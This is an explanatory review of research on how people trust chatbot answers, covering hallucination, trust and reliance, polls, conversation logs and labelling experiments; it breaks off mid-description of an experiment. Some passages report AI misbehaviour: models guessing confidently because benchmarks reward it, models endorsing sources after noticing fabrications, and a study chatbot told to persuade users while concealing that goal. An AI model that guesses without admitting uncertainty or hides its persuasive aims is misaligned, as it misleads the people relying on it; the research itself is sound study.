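# Trust in AI chatbot answers and the effect of how chatbots communicate

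## What does it mean to trust a chatbot's answer?

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary written language. People now ask chatbots questions they would once have taken to a search engine, a reference book or a well-informed friend, and they must decide whether to believe each answer, check it or set it aside. Researchers who study trust in chatbots examine how people make that decision, which features of an answer influence them, and how well their trust matches the answers' accuracy. Most of the field's vocabulary is older than chatbots. Some comes from management scholars who studied trust between colleagues, and much of the rest comes from engineers who studied how pilots, ships' crews and factory operators decide when to leave a task to a machine.

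### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot uses a large language model (LLM) to write its answers. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text until it can predict how a passage is likely to continue, then train it further to answer users. To write an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many chatbots can also search the web first and add the pages they find to the text that the model continues. The model writes the same way with or without a search, and nothing in that process guarantees that a sentence is checked against the facts.

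Training of this kind makes a model very good at the form of text. It learns spelling and grammar because their patterns recur constantly, but birthdays follow no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then among the strongest openly available models, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The model had learned what a birthday looks like, so each answer was a plausible date. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

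Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model will make some errors of this kind even if every sentence in its training text is true. Suppose someone takes a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and plausible false ones, and uses the probability that the model gives each statement as a test: above a certain threshold it counts as valid, below it as an error. The model's own rate of error in generating text then obeys

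error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate of the test) − V/E − δ

where V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration that is usually small after the first stage of training. For spelling, the test hardly ever fails and the bound is close to zero. For birthdays nothing separates the true from the false, and each person has one right date against 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny and the bound bites. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from the first stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

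The second stage of training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that it fails to do so reliably because of how developers score models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting it doesn't know. The model may well have usable information about its own reliability. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents an instrument for rating how reliable models seem to their users, points to evidence that larger models are reasonably good at judging their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But readers see only the text of the answer, where a wrong date reads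 just like a right one.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. They distinguished trust from three grounds for it: ability (competence at the task), benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity (adherence to principles that this person accepts). Because ability is specific to a domain, they considered the question "Do you trust them?" incomplete without "to do what?" A chatbot, for example, can be excellent at rewording a letter but poor at recalling court cases.

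This definition may not cover chatbots. Mayer and colleagues restricted it to parties whom the truster sees as acting of their own will. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust the weather. Some users probably see a chatbot this way, as something like a colleague, while others see it as something like the weather.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on people working with automated systems, avoid the difficulty by letting the trusted agent be a machine. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that the agent will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. An attitude is one step further from action than a willingness is. In their model, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour, but factors such as workload, time pressure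 and confidence in one's own skill also affect these steps. A researcher who uses "trust" to mean the intention or the act can't separate the effect of trust from the effects of those factors.

Trust in a chatbot is a person's expectation that an answer, or the system as a whole, will serve them well when they cannot be sure that it will. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an answer or adopting it as one's own. Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves to be trusted on a given kind of question.

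Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. A nurse may fully trust a chatbot to convert a dose correctly but not use it because her hospital forbids it. A traveller with a fever may rely on a chatbot's translation to talk to a pharmacist, despite serious doubts about it, because the alternative is pointing and miming. Lee and See describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit, which is roughly a case of trustworthiness without trust or reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief with six citations to cases that an LLM had invented. They relied on the LLM, and presumably trusted it, although it was not trustworthy for that task.

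People also rely on chatbots for reasons that have little to do with trust. Ibrahim and colleagues mention saving time, reducing workload and finding out what the system can do. This limits what a survey about trust can establish. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice, and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice when they should.

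### Accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones

Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer from an AI, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones, which has little to do with how much a person relies on the AI overall.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. She works out the eight questions where she rejects the AI's answer herself and gets half of them right, so her score is 76 plus 4, or 80, the same as the AI alone. If she accepted the same 76 right answers but only 4 of the wrong ones, she would work out 20 questions herself, get 10 right, and score 86.

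| How the user accepts answers | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct on her own | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 of 0 | 80 |
| Accepts nearly everything | 76 | 16 | 4 of 8 | 80 |
| Rejects one answer in five at random | 64 | 16 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| Rejects most of the wrong answers | 76 | 4 | 10 of 20 | 86 |
| Rejects exactly the wrong answers | 80 | 0 | 10 of 20 | 90 |

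In the last three rows, the person accepts 80 answers out of 100, and her score ranges from 74 to 90. If a general warning to be more sceptical only makes her reject more answers at random, each extra rejection lowers her score by three-tenths of a point on average, because she swaps an 80 per cent chance of being right for a 50 per cent chance. Her score also depends on her own skill. If she could never answer a question by herself, catching the AI's errors would not raise her score, though she would know which questions to take elsewhere.

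Counting acceptances like this can overstate overreliance, because the user might have given some of those 16 wrong answers even without the AI. Raees and Papangelis describe an alternative, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, that counts only cases where the participant and the AI disagree. The participant answers first, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. One measure is how often she switched when she was wrong and the AI was right. The other is how often she kept her answer when she was right and the AI was wrong. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review had people answer first in this way. This makes the measurement cleaner but the experiment less realistic, since people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't have an answer yet.

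### Calibration and discrimination

A user needs some sense of which answers are right in order to keep those and reject the wrong ones. That sense can be poor in calibration or in discrimination. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches the actual share of right answers. If she is well calibrated, 80 per cent of the answers she is 80 per cent sure of are right. Discrimination is the ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

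Suppose two readers judge the same 100 chatbot answers, 80 of which are right. Ana says she is 80 per cent sure of every answer. Her calibration is perfect because her confidence matches the share of answers that are right, but she has no discrimination because she gives right and wrong answers the same number. Ben says he is 99 per cent sure of each right answer and 90 per cent sure of each wrong one. He separates them perfectly, but his calibration is very poor because none of the answers he was 90 per cent sure of is right.

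If each of them has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly without help and acts on these numbers, both accept every answer and score 80. Ben could raise his score to 90 by rejecting any answer he is less than 95 per cent sure of. No such rule can help Ana, who needs better information about the individual answers.

Other authors make much the same distinction in different terms. Lee and See write about calibration and "resolution", which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in what the machine can do. They add specificity, which is whether trust applies to the system as a whole or to particular functions and moments. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) borrows "sensitivity" and "criterion" from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well a reader tells sound answers from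 unsound ones, which Ben does perfectly. The criterion is the point at which a reader starts to doubt an answer, and Ben's is in the wrong place.

### The checks people apply to what others tell them

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, proposed that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for sorting good information from bad, which evolved together with language because listening benefits people only if they can limit the harm from error and deceit. They called this capacity epistemic vigilance and described it as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. They compared it to a busy street, where people can walk close together without fear of collision because everyone keeps some watch on everyone else.

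Some psychologists think people are more gullible than that. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Participants who were distracted when the signal came tended to remember false statements as true, as though the mind accepts first and corrects later. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to make the effort to doubt these statements, because it didn't matter to them what a Monishna is. They cite a later experiment with statements that would matter to a listener if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", in which the automatic acceptance disappeared. If they are right, we would expect people to scrutinize a chatbot's answers least when they ask idle questions.

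A vigilant listener checks both the source and the content of a claim, asking whether the speaker is competent on the topic and means well, and noticing whether the claim fits what the listener already believes. For example, someone who thinks Gil is a doctor and then hears that he is 22 will notice the conflict, because medical training takes years, and will have to doubt either the speaker or the belief that Gil is a doctor.

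Readers can judge a web page by its publisher and perhaps its author, and a search engine lists it beside other pages that may disagree. A human adviser has a reputation, interests and a record. Kubsch argues that a chatbot offers almost none of this. Its answer draws on more sources than it can name, and no speaker stakes a reputation on the particular claim. A person's confidence is informative because people who are confidently wrong lose credibility over time, but a model's prose can sound just as confident without that risk. The argument is theoretical, and it goes a little far, since the company behind a chatbot has a reputation to lose and regular users do learn something about the chatbot's record. But they learn mostly from questions where they could see the result, and a good record on recipes is weak evidence that a chatbot will be right about case law.

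A chatbot may also describe the sources for its own claims. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, give the example of an assistant that writes, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." The assistant has made the claim, named the authority for it and described what the authority says, but the reader has not seen the notice. If she asks whether the date is certain, the same system answers. Biswas and Lin examined about 369,000 answers in shared or donated chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025. They found that 31.9 per cent invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33 per cent included an explicit web address. The gap is wide, although the second figure may understate what users saw on screen, since the saved records do not always preserve links and chatbots that search the web show sources more often.

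A good human adviser who cites a report has usually formed a view on whether it is sound, but a user cannot assume that a chatbot has. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes tests of six models, with over a million trials. The models reliably spotted fabricated statistics shown in isolation, but treated similar ones as valid when summarising several sources. Sometimes a model flagged the fabrication in its reasoning and still endorsed the source.

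So the reader has to rely on the content check, which is only as good as what she already knows. Kubsch imagines a student who asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. A correct answer is that some of the energy turns into heat and sound as the ball deforms against the floor. Another possible answer is that each bounce uses up energy, which a student who has learned that energy is conserved will reject at once. A third is that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, so a little of its kinetic energy dissipates. This is wrong, because the ball regains that kinetic energy as it falls, but it is phrased like a physics textbook, and a student who has never met the theorem will find nothing in it that contradicts what she knows. She may still notice that she can't quite place the claim. She can then accept it because it sounds technical,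 or leave the question open and ask a teacher, which takes some of the time that the chatbot was supposed to save.

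## How far do people trust AI answers, and how often do they check them?

Most Americans say they are wary of information from AI, though people who use chatbots are much less wary than people who don't. How wary people seem also depends on the answer choices a poll offers. Polls record only what people say about themselves. Saved conversations are better evidence of what people do because they show whether a user questioned an answer, but they don't show whether the user then checked it elsewhere.

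### What Americans say about AI in general

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults from 19 to 23 March 2026. When asked how much of the time they think they can trust "the information generated ...", 21 per cent chose "most of the time" or "almost all of the time", while 76 per cent chose "only some of the time" or "hardly ever". The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation, found more trust. NORC asked 1,090 US adults from 7 to 9 November 2025, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" Half had some trust or a lot.

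| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Share | NORC, November 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all of the time | 3% | A lot of trust | 5% |
| Most of the time | 18% | Some trust | 45% |
| Only some of the time | 49% | Not much trust | 31% |
| Hardly ever | 27% | No trust at all | 19% |

Nearly half of the respondents in each poll picked the answer containing "some". NORC places that answer second from the top and counts it as trust, whereas Quinnipiac places it third and groups it with "hardly ever". Counting "some" as trust in both polls gives totals of 70 per cent for Quinnipiac and 50 per cent for NORC, while counting it as distrust gives 21 and 5 per cent. Quinnipiac's respondents are more trusting either way, so the answer options could explain the whole apparent gap. To measure the effect of the options exactly, a pollster would have to give each version to a random half of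 the same sample.

The two scales also differ slightly, because Quinnipiac's measures how often people think they can trust AI and NORC's measures how much they trust it. Someone who thinks AI is right nine times in ten, and who checks anything important, could honestly answer "most of the time" to Quinnipiac and "some trust" to NORC.

The cut-off also affects comparisons between groups. In Quinnipiac's poll, people with a four-year degree are only slightly more likely than people without one to trust AI at least most of the time (22 per cent against 19 per cent), but much more likely to trust it at least some of the time (80 per cent against 63 per cent). The gap is also wide on NORC's scale, where 61 per cent of graduates have some or a lot of trust, compared with 41 per cent of people who stopped at high school or earlier.

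Neither question mentions chatbots. Quinnipiac's interviewers introduced AI as technology that creates text and images and makes decisions, and people may think of many different things when they hear the term. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 which technology they first think of when they hear "AI". About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. So a person who tells a pollster that she hardly ever trusts AI may be thinking of fake videos, and may still be happy with the answers she gets from ChatGPT.

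In the same Quinnipiac poll, 51 per cent said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37 per cent in April 2025, while trust had barely changed. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking". It seems less of a contradiction if we distinguish trust from reliance, because people can sensibly use a source they trust only some of the time, provided little is at stake or they can check what matters.

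### Users trust AI more, but not necessarily because they use it

In NORC's poll, 80 per cent of people who use AI daily in their personal lives have some or a lot of trust in its information. The share is 73 per cent among weekly users, 56 per cent among occasional users and 20 per cent among people who never use it. Never-users make up 38 per cent of adults, and without them the overall share would be roughly two-thirds instead of half.

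Polls on narrower subjects show the same gap between users and non-users. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. Of those who had used AI for advice about their physical health in the past year, 69 per cent trusted AI tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18 per cent of those who had not. For mental health, the figures were 62 and 16 per cent. In an annual international survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, 44 per cent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users (*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026).

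NORC suggests that familiarity with AI builds confidence in it, while the Reuters Institute treats trust as one reason people use chatbots for news. Both explanations fit the figures, because a survey that questions each person only once cannot show whether trust or use came first.

Trust probably leads to use at least some of the time. About half of the adults Gottfried and colleagues surveyed never use chatbots, and a majority of these non-users gave possible inaccuracy as a reason, though the most common major reason was lack of interest, cited by six in ten. People can also give up on a chatbot after finding a bad mistake, so the remaining users are those who encountered or noticed fewer bad mistakes.

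Another factor, such as education, may also lead people both to use AI and to trust it. In NORC's poll, 78 per cent of graduates use AI in their personal lives, against 50 per cent of people with a high school education or less, and, as we saw, graduates trust it more. Trust also rises with income, from 35 per cent in the lowest band to 58 per cent in the highest. Adults aged 30 to 44 and those aged 45 to 59 use AI about equally (65 and 66 per cent), but 42 per cent of the younger group trust it, against 55 per cent of the older group. Use alone can't explain that difference, though some of it may be chance because each age group probably has only a few hundred people.

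Quinnipiac's trend is a weak test of whether use builds trust. Use rose over the year and trust did not, but the share of people who had never used AI tools fell only from 33 to 27 per cent. Even if trust among that 6 per cent had risen from NORC's level for never-users to its level for occasional users, overall trust would have risen by about two points, which is less than Quinnipiac's margin of error of 3.3 points. A proper test would follow the same people as they take up chatbots, or give access to a random half of a group.

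### Health information

Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, surveyed 5,111 US adults for the Pew Research Center in October 2025. Among people who ever get health information from chatbots, 18 per cent rated it highly accurate (extremely or very accurate), 58 per cent somewhat accurate, and 23 per cent not too accurate or not at all accurate. Among users of other sources, 65 per cent rated information from doctors and other health care providers highly accurate, compared with 48 per cent for major health websites such as WebMD and 7 per cent for social media. Of the people who often get health information from chatbots, 45 per cent rated it highly accurate, against 13 per cent of less frequent users.

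KFF found that 69 per cent of users trust AI for health information. Most of the difference between that figure and these ratings probably comes from the cut-off again, since 76 per cent of the users in Pew's survey thought the information was at least somewhat accurate.

Many people seem to use chatbots for health because the answers come quickly. In KFF's poll, 65 per cent of people who used chatbots for health said a major reason was that they wanted quick information or support, while 18 per cent said a major reason was that the information was as reliable as a health care provider's. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 47 per cent of chatbot health users consider the information extremely or very helpful and another 48 per cent somewhat helpful. An answer can be helpful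 without being highly accurate. For example, a rough explanation of a blood test may help a patient ask better questions at an appointment, where the doctor can correct the chatbot's mistakes.

In May 2026, KFF (2026) asked 2,480 US adults how confident they were that they could tell true from false health information from various sources. For AI chatbots, 56 per cent were very or somewhat confident, rising to 69 per cent among people who use AI for health at least monthly. KFF did not test whether the confident people were better at it. More people (61 per cent) were confident of doing this on social media, even though social media users rate the health information there as far less accurate. Perhaps posts are easier to judge because readers can see who wrote them.

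In KFF's poll from early 2026, 58 per cent of people who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42 per cent of those who had used it for mental health said they did so with a mental health professional. These figures are a loose measure of checking, because many of these people may have had an appointment anyway, others may have checked on a website, and some questions, such as one about a stiff neck, may not need a doctor. Young adults were less likely to follow up. Of all adults under 30, 36 per cent had used AI for physical health advice and 21 per cent had done so without seeing a doctor afterwards, which is more than half of the young users.

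KFF's May poll asked people how often they verify health information, but only information from social media. 36 per cent of users said they check with a health professional every time or most of the time. This figure could easily be mistaken for one about chatbots, because the poll's summary mentions AI users in the same sentence as this lack of checking.

### News, and differences between countries

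The Reuters Institute surveyed people in dozens of countries, but its questions were about news. Twenty per cent of people trust news from AI chatbots, while 37 per cent trust most news most of the time. Ten per cent use chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, and 1 per cent call them their main source of news.

Use varies a good deal by country. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* gives weekly figures from the same survey of 14 per cent in South Korea and 12 per cent in Greece, and notes that use is not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States. iMEdD Lab, a Greek data journalism team, puts the American figure at 6 per cent. The Reuters Institute found that countries with more trust in chatbots for news also tend to use them more, and that this link is much stronger than for social media. Its explanation is that people come across news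 on social media while doing other things, but usually have to decide to ask a chatbot for it. That sounds right to me, but the comparison between countries, like the comparison between individuals, cannot show whether trust or use comes first.

The survey also asked how often people click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Across 27 countries, 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often do so. Only about 9 per cent of respondents use chatbots for news at all, so the share among users is about 4 out of 9, or a little under half. Because both numbers are rounded, it could be anywhere from about 37 to 53 per cent. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reported that 44 per cent of active users trust AI-generated news while "only 4 percent regularly click through". Readers would naturally take this to mean, wrongly, that 96 per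 cent of users rarely look at the sources.

The Reuters Institute reports that 19 per cent of all respondents regularly click through from search engines and 17 per cent from social media, but far more people get news in those ways than from chatbots. To tell whether a chatbot user is less likely to click than a search user, we would need to divide by the number of users of each. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. The share of respondents who regularly click through from chatbots is 1 per cent in the United Kingdom and 8 per cent in South Korea, but more people in South Korea use chatbots for news.

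All of this is self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that people misremember what they did or give the answer that makes them look good. People who click through are also not always checking the answer. Among chatbot users, 51 per cent of those who click through say they want more detail, though those who click through are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news or find out about its source. A third of people who use chatbots for news also ask them to assess how reliable a news source is.

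### What users do in real conversations

Biswas and Lin looked at what people wrote back to chatbots. They combined two collections of English-language conversations, one of chats that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and another of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to give to researchers. They paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 exchanges from 98,007 conversations. An AI model then sorted the user's messages into four groups:

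- **Checking:** the user asks for evidence or confirmation, for example "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"
- **Challenging:** the user says that the answer is wrong or offers a different one.
- **Accepting:** the user carries on without visibly doing either.
- **Not qualifying:** the answer made no checkable claim or recommendation, or the user's message did not engage with it.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7 per cent of the 368,644 exchanges in the first three groups. The rate was 30.3 per cent in the publicly shared conversations and 25.2 per cent in the donated ones. People may well share a conversation because the chatbot said something odd, so neither collection is necessarily typical of ordinary use.

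The model's labels contain errors. One human reviewer, who could not see them, agreed with 89 per cent of the labels for checking, 92 per cent for challenging and 81 per cent for accepting. The true rate of checking or challenging would be around 42 per cent if every message wrongly labelled as accepting was a check or a challenge. It would be about 26 per cent if none was, and every message wrongly labelled as a check or a challenge was an acceptance. This range is rough because the review was small and nobody compared the reviewer's judgements with a second person's.

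A bigger difficulty is that the records contain only what users typed. Someone who looks up an answer in an encyclopedia, finds it correct and asks the next question counts as accepting it. People who close the chat after the first answer are not counted, whether they left satisfied or went to ask a doctor. The 28.7 per cent is therefore the rate at which people who stayed in the conversation questioned the chatbot's answers in the chat. The rate at which people check answers by any means could be higher or lower.

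Biswas and Lin also did not record which answers were correct, so their figure can't tell us whether users question too little.

Questioning varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had a questioning rate of about 71 per cent or more. These highly sceptical conversations made up 14 per cent of those that began with a request for technical help, 12.4 per cent of those that began with a search for information and 5.2 per cent of those that began with a writing task. One likely reason for the difference is that technical advice often fails visibly, for example when a program crashes.

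After challenging an answer, users challenged the next one 34.6 per cent of the time, compared with 10.1 per cent after accepting one. Most of this difference comes from some conversations having more challenges throughout, rather than from one challenge prompting another. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the messages within each conversation, about three-quarters of the difference remained. Some conversations may have more challenges because of the user, the task or a chatbot that kept getting things wrong.

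The wording of an answer only weakly predicted whether the user would question it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, predictions based on features such as hedges, disclaimers and links scored 0.551, while those based on the topic, purpose and stage of the conversation scored 0.592. Users checked and challenged answers with a web address more often than answers without one. Chatbots may give links more often on disputed subjects, so this doesn't show that links make people doubtful. Experiments that add or remove citations are better evidence of their effect.

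Users often had little to check in the answer itself. As described above, 31.9 per cent of answers invoked an authority, but only 1.33 per cent included a web address. The 31.9 per cent figure is probably too high. A reviewer looked at about 20 of the answers that the software had flagged and found that only two-thirds really invoked an authority. That would lower the share to about 21 per cent, still 16 times the share with an address. The 1.33 per cent figure leaves out many of the sources that Perplexity, which is built around web search, shows its users. Only 0.5 per cent of its saved answers had written-out addresses, because the records store many of its sources separately from the text.

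## Does knowing that a text comes from an AI change how people judge it?

Many people tell pollsters they are wary of information from AI, but they may judge an actual answer mostly by its content. To measure how much the source matters, researchers show everyone the same text and vary only what they say about who wrote it. For example, they might randomly assign a third of participants to see an AI label, a third to see a human label, and a third to see no label. Because the text is the same, any difference between the groups' judgments, beyond chance, comes from the label.

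Comparing text labelled as AI-written with text labelled as human-written shows how people rank the two sources. Comparing AI-labelled text with unlabelled text is a better way to predict the effect of a labelling law, since most human writing carries no label.

These experiments can't show whether people would like real AI text more or less than real human text, because they vary only the label, not the text. A label's effect also depends on what other texts readers think they are seeing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. In a chatbot's window, every answer comes from the AI, so a label doesn't distinguish one answer from another.

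### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before LLM chatbots such as ChatGPT existed, psychologists ran similar experiments with statistical models that forecast a number. They reached two results that seem to conflict.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each one. Others made the 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model and $1.38 using their own forecasts.

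Across five such studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better overall, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model make mistakes reduced people's confidence in it, but seeing a human make larger mistakes did not consistently reduce their confidence in the human. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them advice of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The measure was how far each person moved towards the advice:

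weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Logg and colleagues found that people changed their estimates more after advice from an algorithm than after advice from other people. They measured how far each person moved toward the advice, so someone who guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and then answered 153 had moved halfway, a score of 0.5. The average was 0.45 for the algorithm's advice and 0.30 for other people's. Forecasts of song rankings and of romantic attraction showed similar gaps. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers wrongly expected participants to prefer the human advice.

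Whether people have seen the algorithm make mistakes explains much of the conflict. Logg's participants had not seen any. Dietvorst's participants who had seen no forecasts preferred the model or were about evenly split. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found that the aversion disappears as the error shown to participants gets smaller.

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. Logg and colleagues reused one of Dietvorst's forecasting tasks without showing any past results. They found that 88 per cent of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66 per cent chose it over themselves. Professional expertise also reduces reliance on algorithms. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and with algorithmic advice they forecast less accurately than lay people did.

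The type of task probably explains some of the remaining difference. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. But their own participants favoured the algorithm even on romantic attraction, so people aren't always averse to algorithms on subjective tasks.

Dietvorst's participants learned the actual outcome after every forecast they watched, but chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was correct. I therefore expect many of them to behave more like Logg's participants until they run into an obvious mistake.

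### Labels on articles and arguments

A chatbot gives reasons as well as a verdict, and readers can judge those reasons for themselves. Experiments with labelled text have had mixed results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a probability sample of UK adults (drawn at random from the population instead of from volunteers). An AI label made an article seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

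Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured whether people changed their minds. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one (95 per cent confidence interval: 2.89 less to 0.80 more) and 0.11 points more than with no label (1.73 less to 1.96 more). These results are consistent with the AI label making the messages slightly less persuasive, but not much less.

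About 95 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. Among older participants, however, the AI label reduced the shift by 3.13 points compared with the human label. The labels also made no significant difference to accuracy ratings, unlike in the UK experiment. One possible reason is that the AI label included the word "expert", which a plain AI label would not.

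How persuasive people say a message is can differ from how much it persuades them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent, but they thought the advice was just as good and were as willing to use it. So a label may lower people's opinion of the author without greatly reducing the text's influence.

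### Medical advice

People rate medical advice as less credible when they think it comes from an AI. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, randomly assigned 1,502 US adults to read advice from a nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The nurse's advice scored 3.53 on a five-point credibility scale, ChatGPT's 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13, so describing the AI as a specialist gave it no advantage.

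Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. For chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care. The counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely. Across this case and one about diet, intuitive advice scored 3.46 for credibility and counterintuitive advice scored 3.12. This difference of 0.34 is about as large as the one between the nurse and the AI sources. When participants judged whether the patient should follow the advice, its content mattered more than its source.

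The survey excluded anyone who could not correctly name the source. This makes the test cleaner, but it probably overstates the effect on ordinary readers, some of whom would not notice the label.

A doctor's involvement may not remove the penalty for AI advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated advice labelled "AI" 0.28 standard deviations less reliable than advice labelled "human", and advice labelled "human + AI" 0.29 standard deviations less reliable. These gaps are small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the "human" version would rate it higher than a random reader of the "AI" version would rate theirs about 58 per cent of the time. Readers found all the versions equally easy to understand.

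Doctors may react differently. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors rated diagnostic advice more highly when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human radiologist. All the advice was correct, and the doctors could compare it with the X-ray.

### The cost of admitting to AI use

A person who passes off a chatbot's work as their own risks being distrusted, but disclosing AI use can also reduce trust. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants on how people judge someone who discloses using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an account from the researchers' university, reports three of the results. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18 per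 cent when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20 per cent when the designer disclosed using AI.

Disclosing AI use still reduced trust when the wording was gentler, such as saying that AI only did the proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output, and when disclosure was mandatory. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

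Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. If exposure lowers trust twice as much as disclosure does, someone who cares only about being trusted still has an incentive to keep quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below one half.

### Telling users what a chatbot wants

Readers of an AI label learn what produced the text, but not why someone had it produced. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the two kinds of disclosure side by side. Between 26 and 31 July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each chatted with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence, and to keep that goal from the user. The experiment had three arms:

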